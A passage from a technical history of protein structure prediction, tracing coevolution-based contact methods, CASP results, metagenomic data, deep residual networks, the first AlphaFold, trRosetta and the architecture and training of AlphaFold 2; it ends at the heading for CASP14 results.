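For 12 of the 15 proteins, the chosen model had an RMSD of 2.7 to 4.8 ångströms from the experimental structure over at least three quarters of the residues. The model of Ras, a human signalling protein, had an RMSD of 3.5 ångströms over all 161 residues. The worst model fitted only 47 of 108 residues. Attempts to build models from mutual information failed. The method needed only about one predicted contact for every two residues, and it could work even when 30% to 50% of the contacts were wrong, partly because wrong contacts are often inconsistent with one another or with the rest of the structure.

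These models were far cruder than Rosetta's best, and all 15 proteins came from families with thousands of known sequences. Still, a few hundred candidates were enough for proteins well beyond the reach of fragment assembly.

### What the advance needed

Because their method needed no high-performance computing, Marks and colleagues asked how much earlier it could have worked. They repeated the predictions for four families with alignments from 20 past releases of Pfam, a database of protein families, going back 13 years. CheY, a bacterial signalling protein, could have been predicted to 3.3 ångströms in 1999 from the 600 or so sequences then available. Ribonuclease H needed 5,000 to 6,000 sequences and did not get below 4 ångströms until about 2008. These figures somewhat overstate the method's accuracy, because they are for the best of 400 candidates, chosen using the known structure. Even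 so, they suggest that only the statistical idea was missing for CheY, while ribonuclease H also needed more sequences.

*Coevolution took us here, but it's not enough* (2026), a blog post by a researcher who writes as couteiral, argues that reliance on coevolution now limits progress. It describes the early methods as needing a great deal of computation, which fits the 2009 version, which took two days to process 70 columns. After the mean-field method of 2011, finding contacts took very little computation compared with Rosetta@home or Anton.

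Meanwhile, the number of known sequences kept growing. In 2011 there were about 1,700 finished bacterial genome projects and 8,300 under way. By March 2014, UniProt held 52 million sequences and the PDB about 100,000 structures, according to *FreeContact*, and UniProt had more than tripled in size by 2020. Biologists were sequencing genomes for other reasons, so structure predictors got most of this data for free.

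### Target T0806 in CASP11

Coevolution methods had their first striking success in CASP in 2014, when Baker's group combined contacts from GREMLIN with Rosetta. *Large-scale determination of previously unsolved protein structures using evolutionary information* (Ovchinnikov, Kinch and colleagues, 2015) describes the group's prediction for T0806, a free modelling target of 256 residues. It was within 3.6 ångströms RMSD of the crystal structure over the full length. The group considered this and a second prediction much more accurate than anything in the previous 20 years of CASP for proteins of over 100 residues without relatives of known structure.

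Computing power did matter here. Rosetta@home ran many independent searches, which added contacts gradually, starting with those between residues close together in the chain. Another program then recombined parts of the best models and refined the results. The group's automatic server used the contacts but lacked this last step, and its model was 11.6 ångströms off. But without contacts, Rosetta did not converge on any structure. When the group ran the full procedure for longer after the contest, its lowest-energy model matched 245 of the residues to within 2.1 ångströms.

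More search had added almost nothing to Rosetta's accuracy on hard targets when no contacts were available. Good contacts left a much smaller space to explore, and extra search then helped, at least on this protein. The benefit of more computing therefore depended on the method and the data.

The success barely moved the CASP11 averages because T0806 belonged to a large family, and most free modelling targets did not.

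### How accuracy depends on the number of sequences

With few sequences, chance correlations hide the real ones. In the simplified setting of the three-position example, two unrelated positions show a chance correlation of about 1/√M, where M is the number of independent sequences. For M = 100 that is 0.1. A protein of 100 residues has 4,950 pairs of positions, and if none were related, about 13 would still have correlations stronger than 0.3, positive or negative. A true correlation of 0.25 would therefore be hard to spot. With 1,000 sequences, about 13 unrelated pairs would still exceed 0.1, but a true correlation of 0.25 would stand out.

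The number of sequences required varies by family. Morcos and colleagues removed sequences at random from two alignments and found that an M_eff of about 250 was enough for the top few pairs to be nearly all correct. Predicting enough contacts to fold a whole protein takes more sequences. With four sequences per residue, about half of GREMLIN's top 1.5L contacts were correct, where L is the protein's length. Baker's group used that ratio as the minimum when it looked for unsolved families to model in 2015, and its calculations converged for 58 of 121.

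Ovchinnikov, Park and colleagues (2017), in *Protein structure determination using metagenome sequence data*, measured the effect more systematically. They used a quantity called Nf, the number of sequence clusters at 80% identity divided by the square root of the protein's length. A protein of 100 residues needs 640 clusters for an Nf of 64, and one of 400 residues needs 1,280. They took 27 large families with known structures, deleted part of each alignment, and predicted the structures again with the same program. They scored the models by TM-score, which ranges from 0 to 1, with values above 0.5 usually indicating the right fold. With refinement, the average score passed 0.5 at an Nf of about 16, although the paper elsewhere gives 32 as the threshold. At an Nf of 64, the models were typically as good as template-based ones.

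This experiment varied the amount of data while keeping the method fixed, much as the Rosetta@home runs varied computing power. A fourfold increase in the effective number of sequences could turn a roughly correct fold into a useful model.

### Contact precision up to CASP12

CASP has scored contact predictions separately since 1996. It counts two residues as in contact if their beta carbons, the first atoms of their side chains, are within 8 ångströms. The usual measure is the percentage of correct predictions among the L/5 most confident long-range ones, where L is the protein's length and long-range means at least 24 positions apart in the sequence. *Assessment of contact predictions in CASP12* (Schaarschmidt, Monastyrskyy and colleagues, 2018) reports that the best group's average for free modelling targets was 21% in CASP10 (2012), 27% in CASP11 and 47% in CASP12 (2016). In CASP12, 26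 groups did better than the best group in CASP11.

These percentages are lower than the 84% that Morcos and colleagues reported, but the tests differed. They chose large families, included contacts between residues only about five positions apart in the sequence, and counted a contact if any atom of one residue was within 8 ångströms of any atom of the other. CASP used whatever hard targets laboratories supplied.

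Schaarschmidt and colleagues credit the jump in CASP12 to the combination of coevolution, machine learning and larger databases. Alignment depth, the effective number of sequences divided by protein length, explained about 56% of the variation in precision between targets, while protein length explained only about 3%. These figures compare targets within one round, so they don't show how much of the rise between rounds came from having more sequences.

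Better statistics for finding couplings can't have been the whole cause either. Two entries that used pseudolikelihood couplings alone, one of them GREMLIN, placed 25th and 26th of 32 on the assessors' main score. Most groups near the top fed couplings into neural networks trained on known structures to recognize real contact patterns. Some of these predictions were more than 50% correct with only 0.1 effective sequences per residue, well below the 0.3 to 1 that earlier work had considered necessary. The exact scores deserve some caution, since Buchan and Jones (2017), in *Improved protein contact predictions with the MetaPSICOV2 server in CASP12*, reported a precision of 43% for their own server and warned that the assessment may have overestimated it.

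Higher precision did not always produce a better structure. The assessors ran Rosetta on 14 single-domain targets with and without each group's contacts, making 2.63 million models in all. On one target, contacts raised the best GDT_TS from 35 to 52. On another, some contact lists with nearly perfect precision gave little or no improvement. Half of the targets stayed at or below a GDT_TS of about 30 whichever contacts were used, although 1,000 simplified models per setting was a small search by Rosetta's standards. The gain was smallest for targets with fewer than one effective sequence per 20 residues.

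### Sequences from soil, seawater and the gut

A protein family can be small because nobody has sequenced most of its members. Metagenomics helps by sequencing all the DNA in a sample, such as soil or seawater, without growing each organism separately. In a 2017 paper, Ovchinnikov and colleagues added such sequences to the alignments of 5,211 families that had no known structure and no reliable template. For some families, the number of sequences rose a hundredfold. The share of families with an Nf of at least 64 rose from 8% to 25%, and the share with at least 32 rose from 16% to 33%.

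This made 1,297 families candidates for modelling. The researchers modelled the 921 with enough predicted long-range contacts. The calculations converged for 614 families, giving models the researchers considered reliable, and 137 of these had folds that did not match anything in the PDB. To check the procedure, they ran it on 81 domains with known structures. It converged for 42, and 38 of those models had a TM-score above 0.6. Crystallographers published structures from five of the 614 families while the paper was in preparation, and all five resembled the models.

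The new models filled about 12% of the gap in structural knowledge of protein families, mainly because of data that other scientists had collected to study microbial communities. The work still relied on volunteers' computers to run Rosetta. The test on 27 families took about 20,000 models per protein, which required considerable computing but was within reach of an academic group.

Later additions of sequences helped less predictably. In *Fueling ab initio folding with marine metagenomics enables structure and function predictions*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2019) used 97 million genes from the oceans to model 27 more families. *How much metagenome data is needed for protein structure prediction* reports that a later project used 4.25 billion sequences from four environments to produce structures for 1,044 families, and concludes that more sequences often do not lead to more structures.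 New sequences help when they belong to families that have too few, so microbial samples do little for families found only in animals or plants.

Many new sequences belong to no known family. *Unraveling the functional dark matter through global metagenomics* reports 1.17 billion protein sequences with no similarity to Pfam or to about 100,000 reference genomes. Some of them form 106,198 new clusters with more than 100 members each. These sequences cannot deepen the alignments of older families, and many of the new clusters are too small for coevolution methods. A cluster of 100 sequences gives a protein of 100 residues an Nf of 10 at most.

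## Deep residual networks and the first AlphaFold

By 2016, the best contact predictors were passing coevolution scores through neural networks trained on known structures. That year Jinbo Xu's group at the Toyota Technological Institute at Chicago predicted contacts much more accurately from the same kind of scores by using a deep residual network, a much deeper design developed for image recognition. DeepMind entered CASP13 in 2018 with a larger network of this kind, the first AlphaFold, and won the free modelling category by a wide margin. Other groups already had several of its main ideas, and a university team reported better results on the same targets within a year.

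### The contact map as an image

A contact map for a protein of L residues is an L × L grid, with a 1 in each cell whose two residues touch and a 0 everywhere else. Earlier networks filled in this grid one cell at a time. In MetaPSICOV, the best contact predictor in CASP11, one network scored each pair of residues independently, and a second, trained separately, adjusted each score based on neighbouring pairs.

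*Accurate De Novo Prediction of Protein Contact Map by Ultra-Deep Learning Model* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2016) treats the whole contact map as an image in which each pair of residues is a pixel. Its program, RaptorX-Contact, labels all the pixels together, much as image software might mark which parts of a photograph show a road.

Contacts form patterns that help distinguish them from noise. Two strands side by side in a sheet touch at a series of positions, which appear as a diagonal line in the contact map. A strong coupling with nothing around it may well be noise, while a row of weaker ones along a diagonal is probably a pair of strands. A Potts model can't use these patterns because it is fitted to the sequences of one family and contains no information about what folded proteins look like. RaptorX-Contact learned them from 6,767 proteins of known structure.

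The program has two networks. The first works along the chain and takes 26 numbers for each residue: a score for each of the 20 amino acids at that position in the protein family, and predictions of local shape and exposure to water. For each pair of residues, the program joins the first network's results for the two residues and for the one halfway between them. It adds the pair's coupling score from CCMpred, their mutual information and a general score for how readily the two types of amino acid touch. The second network, with about 60 layers, turns this grid into a probability of contact for every pair.

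Fewer than 2% of residue pairs are contacts, so a network could reach 98% accuracy by predicting no contacts. Wang and colleagues therefore gave the true contacts extra weight in the loss function.

### Residual connections and depth

Each layer of the second network is a convolution, which recalculates every cell of the grid from a small window around it, usually 3 × 3 or 5 × 5 cells. With 3 × 3 windows, each layer brings in information from one position farther away, so 60 layers bring it in from up to 60 positions away. Later layers can combine small patterns into larger ones, such as several paired strands into a sheet.

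Very deep networks used to be hard to train. Training adjusts each layer according to how a small change there would affect the final error. The program calculates this effect backwards from the output, multiplying by a further factor at every layer. If the factors are typically 0.8, only 0.8^60, or about 1.5 millionths, remains after 60 layers, and the first layers hardly learn anything. A residual connection solves this by adding the input of a block of layers to its output:

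X_(l+1) = X_l + f(X_l),

where X_l is the input to block l and f is what its layers compute. The block then only has to learn a correction to its input. If X were a single number, the factor for each block would be 1 + f′(X_l) instead of f′(X_l), so it stays close to 1 even when the block changes little.

Wang and colleagues tested how much depth mattered. For the L/10 most confident long-range contacts, a 9-layer network was about 10 percentage points less precise than a 60-layer one, and a 30-layer network was about 3 points less precise. They could not go beyond 100 layers because their graphics processor (GPU) had only 12 gigabytes of memory, but the small gain from 30 to 60 layers suggests that deeper networks would not have been much more precise.

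### The gain over coevolution alone

The table gives the precision of the L/5 most confidently predicted long-range contacts on four test sets. CAMEO is an automated weekly blind test.

| Test set | CCMpred (coevolution alone) | MetaPSICOV | RaptorX-Contact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 families, many of them large | 76% | 87% | 96% |
| 105 CASP11 targets | 39% | 54% | 77% |
| 398 membrane proteins | 45% | 55% | 73% |
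| 76 hard CAMEO targets | 26% | 42% | 65% |

RaptorX-Contact improved least on large protein families, where coevolution already worked well. Its most important input was CCMpred's output, so most of its advantage must have come from the network and the structures it was trained on, and very little from extra sequences.

The better contacts also produced better structures. Wang and colleagues gave each program's contacts to CNS, a program that experimenters use to determine structures from laboratory data. The contacts from RaptorX-Contact gave the correct fold for 203 of 579 proteins, compared with 79 for MetaPSICOV and 62 for CCMpred.

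### Predicting structures without coevolution

The network did more than remove noise from the coevolution scores. When Wang and colleagues left out the CCMpred scores, precision for the L/10 most confident contacts fell by about 15 points on ordinary proteins and by more on membrane proteins, but most of the precision remained. The network also did nearly as well on membrane proteins when its training set contained none, so it had learned something that applies to proteins in general.

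One CAMEO target showed that RaptorX-Contact wasn't simply copying known structures either. It was the only server to predict the right fold for this target, a human protein with only about 65 effective relatives. The PDB contained a related fruit fly protein with 35% of the same residues, but that protein folds differently and led the other servers to the wrong fold.

In 2021, Xu's group tested a larger residual network with and without coevolution input. It predicted the correct fold for 26 of 32 free modelling targets from CASP13 with this input, and for 18 without it. It also found the correct fold for all the human-designed proteins in the test from a single sequence each, although designed proteins tend to have very regular structures and are probably easier than natural ones. By contrast, AlQuraishi's network at CASP13 used no coevolution data and did badly. Coevolution data was therefore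 very useful to these networks, but a good enough network could sometimes predict the correct fold without it.

### From contacts to distances

A contact map gives two residues the same value, 0, whether they are 9 or 40 ångströms apart. In time for CASP13, Xu's group, DeepMind and the developers of the program DMPfold extended their residual networks to predict distances, according to *Toward the solution of the protein structure prediction problem*.

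Xu (2018), in *Distance-based Protein Folding Powered by Deep Learning*, divided distances into 25 bins, most of them half an ångström wide. For each pair of residues, the network predicts a probability for every bin. The probabilities of the first nine bins, which cover distances up to 8 ångströms, add up to the probability of a contact. Contact probabilities calculated this way were slightly more accurate than those from a network trained directly on contacts. *Deducing high-accuracy protein contact-maps from a triplet of coevolutionary matrices* reports the same benefit for TripletRes, a contact predictor from Yang Zhang's group. Training on distances seems to work better even when only contacts are needed.

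Distances also constrain one another. If residue A is 5 ångströms from B, and B is 6 from C, then A can't be more than 11 from C. With enough approximate distances, a program can work out the shape by geometry, without a long search. Xu used the mean and standard deviation of each predicted distribution to set upper and lower limits for the distance, then gave the limits to CNS, which generated 200 candidate structures per protein.

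Xu tested this on 37 hard targets from CASP12 and got the correct fold for 21 of them using predicted distances. The group's own contact predictions, made from the same alignments, had given the correct fold for 9 or 10 (the preprint has both figures), and the best groups in the contest got 11. The comparison with contacts is not perfectly controlled, because Xu also changed the convolutions slightly and predicted several distances for each pair of residues, but most of the improvement probably came from the change of representation. Once the alignments and other input features were ready, folding all 37 proteins took about four hours on one computer with 20 processors.

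### How the first AlphaFold made a structure

DeepMind's system made more use of the predicted distances. *Improved protein structure prediction using potentials from deep learning* (Senior, Evans and colleagues, 2020) describes four stages.

1. **Features.** The program builds an alignment and fits a Potts model to it by pseudolikelihood. RaptorX-Contact used one summary score for each pair of positions, but AlphaFold's network also receives all 484 raw terms, one for each combination of 22 states.
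2. **Distances.** A residual network with 220 blocks divides the range from 2 to 22 ångströms into 64 bins and predicts a probability for each. It has 21 million parameters, according to *Deep learning methods in protein structure prediction*. Its convolutions are "dilated", meaning that the cells in a window can lie 2, 4 or 8 positions apart. Four blocks can therefore reach 15 positions in each direction instead of 4.
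3. **Potential.** The program turns the probabilities into a smooth energy function for this one protein, which is lowest when the distances between residues match the predictions.
4. **Descent.** Starting from predicted backbone angles, the program repeatedly adjusts all the angles at once in the direction that lowers the energy.

The distance part of the energy function is

V = −Σ_{i<j} [ ln P(d_ij | sequence, alignment) − ln P_ref(d_ij | length) ],

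where d_ij is the distance between residues i and j in the current shape. P comes from the main network. P_ref comes from a smaller network that sees only the protein's length and whether each residue is glycine, so it gives the distances one would expect in any protein of that size. Suppose the main network gives a 30% chance that two residues are about 6 ångströms apart and the reference gives 3%. Putting them at that distance then changes V by −ln 10, or about −2.3. If the main network gave only 0.3%, it would change V by +2.3. Two further terms favour the predicted backbone angles and keep atoms from overlapping.

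Rosetta also minimised an energy, but its energy function was meant to work for every protein and had many local minima. AlphaFold built a separate energy function for each protein, smooth enough to minimise by gradient descent. Each run converged after a few hundred steps. In CASP13, DeepMind made 5,000 runs for each protein, starting most of them from slightly altered versions of the best shapes so far, and kept the shape with the lowest energy. On DeepMind's test proteins, accuracy had stopped rising after a few hundred runs.

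DeepMind began CASP13 with fragment assembly guided by predicted distances and switched to gradient descent partway through the contest. When Senior and colleagues later ran both methods on all the targets, gradient descent did better in every category.

In their ablations, accuracy depended almost entirely on the distances. The full system had an average TM-score of about 0.64 on 377 test proteins, which fell to 0.266 without the distance term. Removing the angle term, the reference or the term against overlaps made only a slight difference. The result for the reference doesn't support AlQuraishi's view, after the conference, that it had a large impact.

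Fine distance resolution also mattered less than one might expect. Senior and colleagues merged neighbouring bins before building the energy function, and accuracy held up until fewer than six remained. Training on 64 bins may still have helped the network to learn.

### Results in CASP13

The main comparisons use TM-score, which is the highest value, over all ways of laying the model on the true structure, of

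TM = (1/L) Σ_i 1 / [1 + (d_i/d_0)²], with d_0 = 1.24 (L − 15)^(1/3) − 1.8.

Here L is the length of the protein and d_i is the distance in ångströms between residue i and its true position. For a protein of 100 residues, d_0 is about 3.7 ångströms, so a residue that far out of place gets half credit and one 11 ångströms out gets about a tenth. Because d_0 grows with length, scores for small and large proteins are easier to compare than with GDT_TS. Senior and colleagues count a score of 0.7 or more as high accuracy.

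AlphaFold reached a TM-score of at least 0.7 on 24 of 43 domains, and the next best method did so on 14. Of the 43, 31 were strictly free modelling domains and 12 belonged to the class between free modelling and template-based modelling, although the AlphaFold paper's abstract calls them all free modelling domains. The assessors' paper gives the number of strictly free modelling domains as 32.

The assessors ranked the groups by the sum of their Z-scores over the targets, with a limit on how much a bad model could count against a group. A Z-score is the number of standard deviations by which a group's model for a target was better than the average. On the 31 free modelling domains, counting the best of each group's five models, AlphaFold scored 52.8 and the runner-up, from Zhang's laboratory, scored 36.6. With the 12 intermediate domains included, the totals were 68.3 and 48.2.

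Z-scores only compare a group with the other entrants, and a group's score would rise if the rest of the field did worse, so the figures 52.8 and 36.6 do not mean that AlphaFold was 44% more accurate. The count of 24 against 14 is a better guide to what biologists gained, although it depends on the chosen threshold. AlphaFold's lead was particularly large for models that scored between 0.6 and 0.7.

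AlphaFold didn't use templates, but it did well even on targets that had them. On those targets it ranked fourth when groups were judged by their first models and first when they were judged by the best of their five. On the hardest targets, though, its models rarely came close to experimental accuracy.

### How far behind the other groups were

In *AlphaFold @ CASP13*, AlQuraishi described AlphaFold's result as roughly two CASPs' worth of progress in one, more exactly about 1.8. He calculated this figure by extending the average improvement per round between CASP10 and CASP12 to CASP13. The second-placed group improved by almost exactly the expected amount, and AlphaFold by nearly twice as much.

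The estimate uses only two intervals between rounds, and AlQuraishi warned readers not to rely on it much. Scores had barely moved in the decade before CASP10, so a longer baseline would make AlphaFold's gain look like far more than two rounds of progress. The comparison with the runner-up doesn't depend on the choice of years and puts AlphaFold about one round, or two years, ahead of the field.

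The field soon caught up with AlphaFold. In August 2019, eight months after the CASP13 conference, Baker's group and colleagues in China submitted a paper on a system called trRosetta, *Improved protein structure prediction using predicted interresidue orientations* (Yang, Anishchenko and colleagues, 2020). For each pair of residues, trRosetta predicted a distance and five angles, which together fix the residues' relative position and orientation. It turned the predictions into an energy function, as AlphaFold did, and minimised that function with Rosetta. On the 31 free modelling domains, trRosetta had an average TM-score of 0.625, against 0.587 for AlphaFold and 0.491 for Zhang's server.

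This test was run after the contest. The training set contained only structures from before the contest, but the researchers had newer sequence databases and added metagenomic sequences, and they acknowledge that they may have overstated their lead. They had also learned from DeepMind's work. Even so, a simpler version of their network that predicted only distances scored 0.537, about halfway between Zhang's server and AlphaFold. Improving the network and the choice of alignment raised this to 0.592, and predicting angles as well accounted for the rest of the gain.

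| | Xu's distance method | AlphaFold | trRosetta |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training structures | about 9,400 | 29,427 | 15,051 |
| Predictions for each pair | 25 distance bins | 64 distance bins | 37 distance bins and 5 angles |
| Training hardware and time | not given | 8 GPUs for about 5 days per network | less computing than AlphaFold |
| Candidate structures per target | 200 | 5,000 | 150 |
| Average TM-score, CASP13 free modelling | 0.36 | 0.587 | 0.625 (in hindsight) |

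trRosetta's developers claim in Du (2021) that it needed less computing for training, but they give no figures. Yang and colleagues obtained the score for Xu's method using models from the public RaptorX server. trRosetta was therefore the only method from university laboratories to reach AlphaFold's accuracy.

AlphaFold's final training run was also within a university's reach. Training one network took eight GPUs five days, or 40 GPU-days. AlphaFold averaged the predictions of four such networks, so the total was 160 GPU-days, or at most about 1.4 × 10^20 operations if each GPU performed 10^13 per second. A laboratory with eight GPUs could have trained all four in about three weeks, so access to this much computing can't explain why DeepMind won. DeepMind may have used far more computing for its research, but the paper doesn't report that amount.

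Other groups besides DeepMind also predicted distances, and TripletRes, like AlphaFold, used raw coevolution data. Xu's group had built an energy function from predicted distances in 2012, with a much weaker network. David Jones, whose group developed PSICOV and MetaPSICOV, advised DeepMind on its methods. No other group in CASP13 had tried to turn the full distance distributions into a smooth energy function and minimize it directly by gradient descent. AlQuraishi guessed that about half of AlphaFold's advantage came from simple ideas like this one and half from careful engineering of the network.

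AlQuraishi also thought that Xu's and Zhang's groups might have known enough between them to rival AlphaFold, but they worked separately. Xu had the better representation, while Zhang's group had the stronger folding program and came second using contacts alone. Yang and colleagues provide a partial test. When they gave the RaptorX server's distances to their own folding program instead of CNS, the average TM-score rose substantially, from 0.36 to 0.45, but stayed below what Zhang's server achieved without distances and well below AlphaFold. To match AlphaFold, Xu's network would also have had to predict distances more accurately. This supports the view that engineering made up much of AlphaFold's lead.

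DeepMind's engineers used several techniques to get more from limited data. They trained the networks on squares of 64 × 64 residue pairs cut from each protein's full map at random offsets, so one protein could supply thousands of different examples. They also varied the alignments by keeping a random half of the sequences. Each network trained on 32 squares per step for 600,000 steps, or about 19 million squares in total, drawn from fewer than 30,000 protein domains.

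AlQuraishi noticed that even coevolution methods unchanged since CASP12 did better in CASP13, and attributed this to the growth of the sequence databases. Part of the rise in scores between the two rounds therefore came from new data that helped everyone, rather than from better networks or more computing.

All these systems still worked in separate stages, according to the review *Protein Structure Prediction* (2026). A statistical program extracted the couplings, a network turned them into contacts or distances, and another program built the structure. The network was trained only to predict the contacts or distances, so errors in the finished structure could not be used to improve the network.

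## AlphaFold 2: architecture, training run and ablations

For CASP14 in 2020, DeepMind replaced the first AlphaFold's design with AlphaFold 2, a new system built around a single network that turns an alignment directly into atomic coordinates. Training could now adjust every part of the network to reduce errors in the finished structure. AlphaFold 2 came close to experimental accuracy on most targets, and its final training run used far less computing than training a large language model of the same year. DeepMind also published ablations, but these are harder to interpret than they look, because some parts of the network can compensate when others are removed.

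### Two tables

AlphaFold 2 begins much as earlier systems did, by searching sequence databases for relatives of the target and lining them up in a multiple sequence alignment (MSA). It also looks for a few related structures to use as templates. The network then works on two tables. The MSA representation has a row for every sequence in the alignment and a column for every residue of the target. The pair representation has a row and a column for every residue, so each cell describes one pair of residues. Every cell in both tables holds a list of numbers whose meaning the network learns in training. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) describes the network in detail.

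Most earlier systems reduced the alignment to coupling scores before passing it to a network. AlphaFold 2's network receives the sequences themselves, although it groups them when there are very many. Soon after the contest, AlQuraishi (2020), in *AlphaFold2 @ CASP14*, pointed out two possible advantages of this approach. The raw sequences may contain patterns across three or more positions, whereas coupling scores describe only two at a time. The network can also learn to give little weight to sequences included in the alignment by mistake.

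### The Evoformer

The main part of the network, the Evoformer, consists of 48 blocks, each of which updates both tables. Many of its operations use attention, a method from language processing by which each cell gathers information from other cells. For each cell i the network computes three lists of numbers, a query q_i, a key k_i and a value v_i. Cell i then receives a weighted sum of the values, Σ_j w_ij v_j, with weights

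w_ij = exp(q_i · k_j / √c + b_ij) / Σ_m exp(q_i · k_m / √c + b_im),

where c is the length of the query and key lists and b_ij is an optional bias. In a convolutional network like the first AlphaFold, information moves only a few positions per layer. Attention can connect any two residues in a single step.

Each block first updates the MSA representation. Row attention exchanges information between the residues of one sequence, with a bias b_ij computed from the pair representation. Adding 2 to the bias for a pair multiplies its weight by about 7.4 relative to the others, so residues that already appear close can exchange more information. Column attention then compares the sequences at one position, and a small network called a transition processes each cell separately.

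The block next updates the pair representation from the alignment, using an operation called the outer product mean:

z_ij ← z_ij + W [ (1/N) Σ_s a_si ⊗ b_sj ].

Here z_ij is the list for residues i and j, N is the number of sequences, and a_si and b_sj are short lists computed from the cells for those residues in sequence s. The symbol ⊗ means multiplying every number in one list by every number in the other, and W is a learned matrix. If a_si and b_sj only recorded the amino acid in each cell, with a 1 for that amino acid and 0 for the rest, the average over sequences would be the table of pair frequencies f_ij(A,B) from which direct coupling analysis starts. The Evoformer can therefore compute a classical coevolution statistic, but it can also learn more useful ones. It repeats the calculation in every block, after the pair representation has influenced the alignment.

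### Triangle updates

A table of pairs describes a possible three-dimensional object only if its entries are consistent. The distances among any three residues i, j and k must obey the triangle inequality, meaning that none can exceed the sum of the other two. The 2018 networks had no mechanism designed to enforce this when predicting distances, and a separate program had to reconcile the results.

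The Evoformer's triangle multiplicative update changes the cell for i and j using the other two sides of every triangle that contains them. Leaving out some normalisation, it is

z_ij ← z_ij + g_ij ⊙ W [ Σ_k a_ik ⊙ b_jk ],

where ⊙ multiplies two lists number by number, a_ik and b_jk come from the cells for those pairs, and g_ij is a gate, a list of values between 0 and 1 that controls how much of the update gets through. Suppose one number in these lists is large when two residues are close. Its product for a given k is large only if i and j are both close to k, in which case they can't be far from each other. The sum collects this evidence from all the other residues. A second version of the update uses the cells for (k,i) and (k,j), since the table stores separate entries for the two directions of a pair.

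Triangle attention serves a similar purpose. The cell for i and j gathers information from the cells for i and every k, with a bias from the cell for j and k, the third side of the triangle. DeepMind developed the multiplicative update as a replacement for triangle attention that required less computation. Jumper and colleagues found that either one alone gave accurate structures, but using both was better.

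The triangle operations make it easy for the relevant cells to exchange information, but they don't force the distances to be consistent. DeepMind left that to training. In *The AlphaFold2 Method Paper*, AlQuraishi (2021) contrasts this approach with attempts by many researchers, including his own group, to impose consistency mathematically. An experiment in *Match and Correct* (2026) suggests that the network learned to use the operations to make distances consistent. When the researchers skipped the operations in more and more blocks, starting from the first, accuracy fell suddenly at around block 30. Violations of the triangle inequality in the intact network also decrease at about that depth.

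Combining each cell of the pair representation with a third residue adds computing time. A stretch of 256 residues has 65,536 cells but nearly 17 million such combinations, and doubling the length multiplies the combinations by eight.

### The structure module

After the last Evoformer block, the structure module produces coordinates. It treats each residue's backbone as a separate rigid body with a position and an orientation, together called its frame. All the residues start with the same position and orientation. The module then moves and rotates them in eight rounds, using the same weights each time. Small additional networks predict the angles of the side chains.

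The structure module doesn't hold the chain together during these moves, so it can adjust every residue at once and let neighbouring residues drift apart for a while. In Rosetta, changing an angle in the middle of the chain moves everything beyond it, so a local improvement can ruin a distant part of the model. A penalty applied late in AlphaFold 2's training discourages broken bonds. After the prediction, a conventional physical energy function removes the remaining irregularities, but this doesn't improve the GDT score. AlphaFold 2 used an explicit energy function only for this last step, although the CASP organisers had expected in 2007 that further progress would require more physics.

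The residues exchange information through invariant point attention (IPA). Each residue generates several points in space, defined relative to its own frame, in addition to the usual queries and keys. Up to constants, the score that determines the attention weight is

q_i · k_j / √c + b_ij − γ Σ_p | T_i(x_ip) − T_j(y_jp) |²,

where x_ip and y_jp are the points generated by residues i and j, T_i and T_j convert them to shared coordinates, b_ij comes from the pair representation and γ is a learned positive number. The last term can only lower the score, so residues whose points lie far apart exchange little. If the whole protein turns or moves, the distances between points stay the same and so do the weights. The network therefore doesn't have to learn the same structural pattern again for every orientation.

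### The frame-aligned loss

The main training loss, frame-aligned point error (FAPE), measures errors from the viewpoint of each residue in turn. It lines up one predicted frame with the corresponding true frame, measures how far every atom is from its true position, and repeats this for all frames:

FAPE = (1 / N_frames N_atoms) Σ_k Σ_i min( 10 Å, | T_k⁻¹(x_i) − T′_k⁻¹(x′_i) | ),

where x_i is a predicted atom position, T_k⁻¹ expresses it in the coordinates of frame k, and the primes mark the true structure.

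A predicted protein might have two halves of equal size, each with a perfect internal structure, but with one half more than 10 ångströms out of place. Measured from any frame, the atoms in the same half have no error and those in the other half have the maximum error of 10 ångströms. The loss averages 5 ångströms, whether the half is misplaced by 15 ångströms or 50. This cap limits the penalty for putting a correct domain in the wrong place.

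FAPE also distinguishes a protein from its mirror image, which has the same distance map but does not occur in nature. AlphaFold 2 is trained end to end. The loss depends on the final coordinates, and every step from the alignment to the coordinates is differentiable, so training can adjust the Evoformer directly to improve the predicted structure.

### Recycling

After AlphaFold 2 produces a structure, it feeds its results back in and runs the whole network again, up to three more times. Four passes through 48 blocks make 192 blocks in all. Training would require a great deal of computation if the program calculated the effect of each weight through every pass. According to AlQuraishi, DeepMind instead varied the number of passes at random and calculated the weight adjustments only for the last pass, so that the network learned to improve a structure at any stage.

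To see how the predicted structure developed inside the network, Jumper and colleagues froze the trained network and trained a separate structure module to read out a structure after each block. For LmrP, a bacterial transport protein, the network had the right structure within the first few blocks. For ORF8, a difficult 106-residue protein from the COVID-19 virus, it rearranged helices and strands through most of its depth before reaching a good structure. This process resembles a search, but the network refines one structure over a fixed number of steps, whereas Rosetta generated thousands of separate candidates.

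### Learning from hidden residues and from its own predictions

DeepMind also hid or altered random residues in the alignment and trained the network to restore them. This resembles the pseudolikelihood method for Potts models, which predicts each residue from the others in its sequence, but AlphaFold 2 can also use the related sequences. The task rewards finding coevolution without prescribing a formula for it. According to AlQuraishi, the supplementary ablations show that the task helped most with shallow alignments and gave no benefit when there was only a single sequence.

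Known structures were scarce, so DeepMind also used self-distillation, in which a trained network supplies training examples for a new one. An earlier version of AlphaFold 2 predicted structures for 355,993 sequences with no experimental structure. DeepMind then retrained the same architecture from scratch, taking 75% of the training examples from these predictions and 25% from the PDB.

A network would gain little from copying predictions it could already make. DeepMind therefore gave the new network a harder version of the task, with fewer related sequences and only part of each protein. It also excluded uncertain parts of the predictions, by a rule that seongokryu, in *SSL for Co-Folding Part 2*, sets out. For each residue i, the confidence is

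c_i = average over nearby j of Σ_r p_ref(r) ln [ p_ref(r) / p_ij(r) ],

where p_ij(r) is the predicted probability that i and j are at distance r, and p_ref(r) is the typical probability for two residues that far apart in the chain. The sum is zero if the prediction is no more specific than the typical one. With only two possible distances, each typically 50% likely, a prediction of 90% and 10% would give about 0.51. Residues below 0.5 did not count towards the loss.

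Self-distillation drew on the large sequence databases and needed no new experimental structures. Jumper and colleagues report that it considerably improved accuracy, although the network was already highly accurate when trained on the PDB alone.

### Results in CASP14

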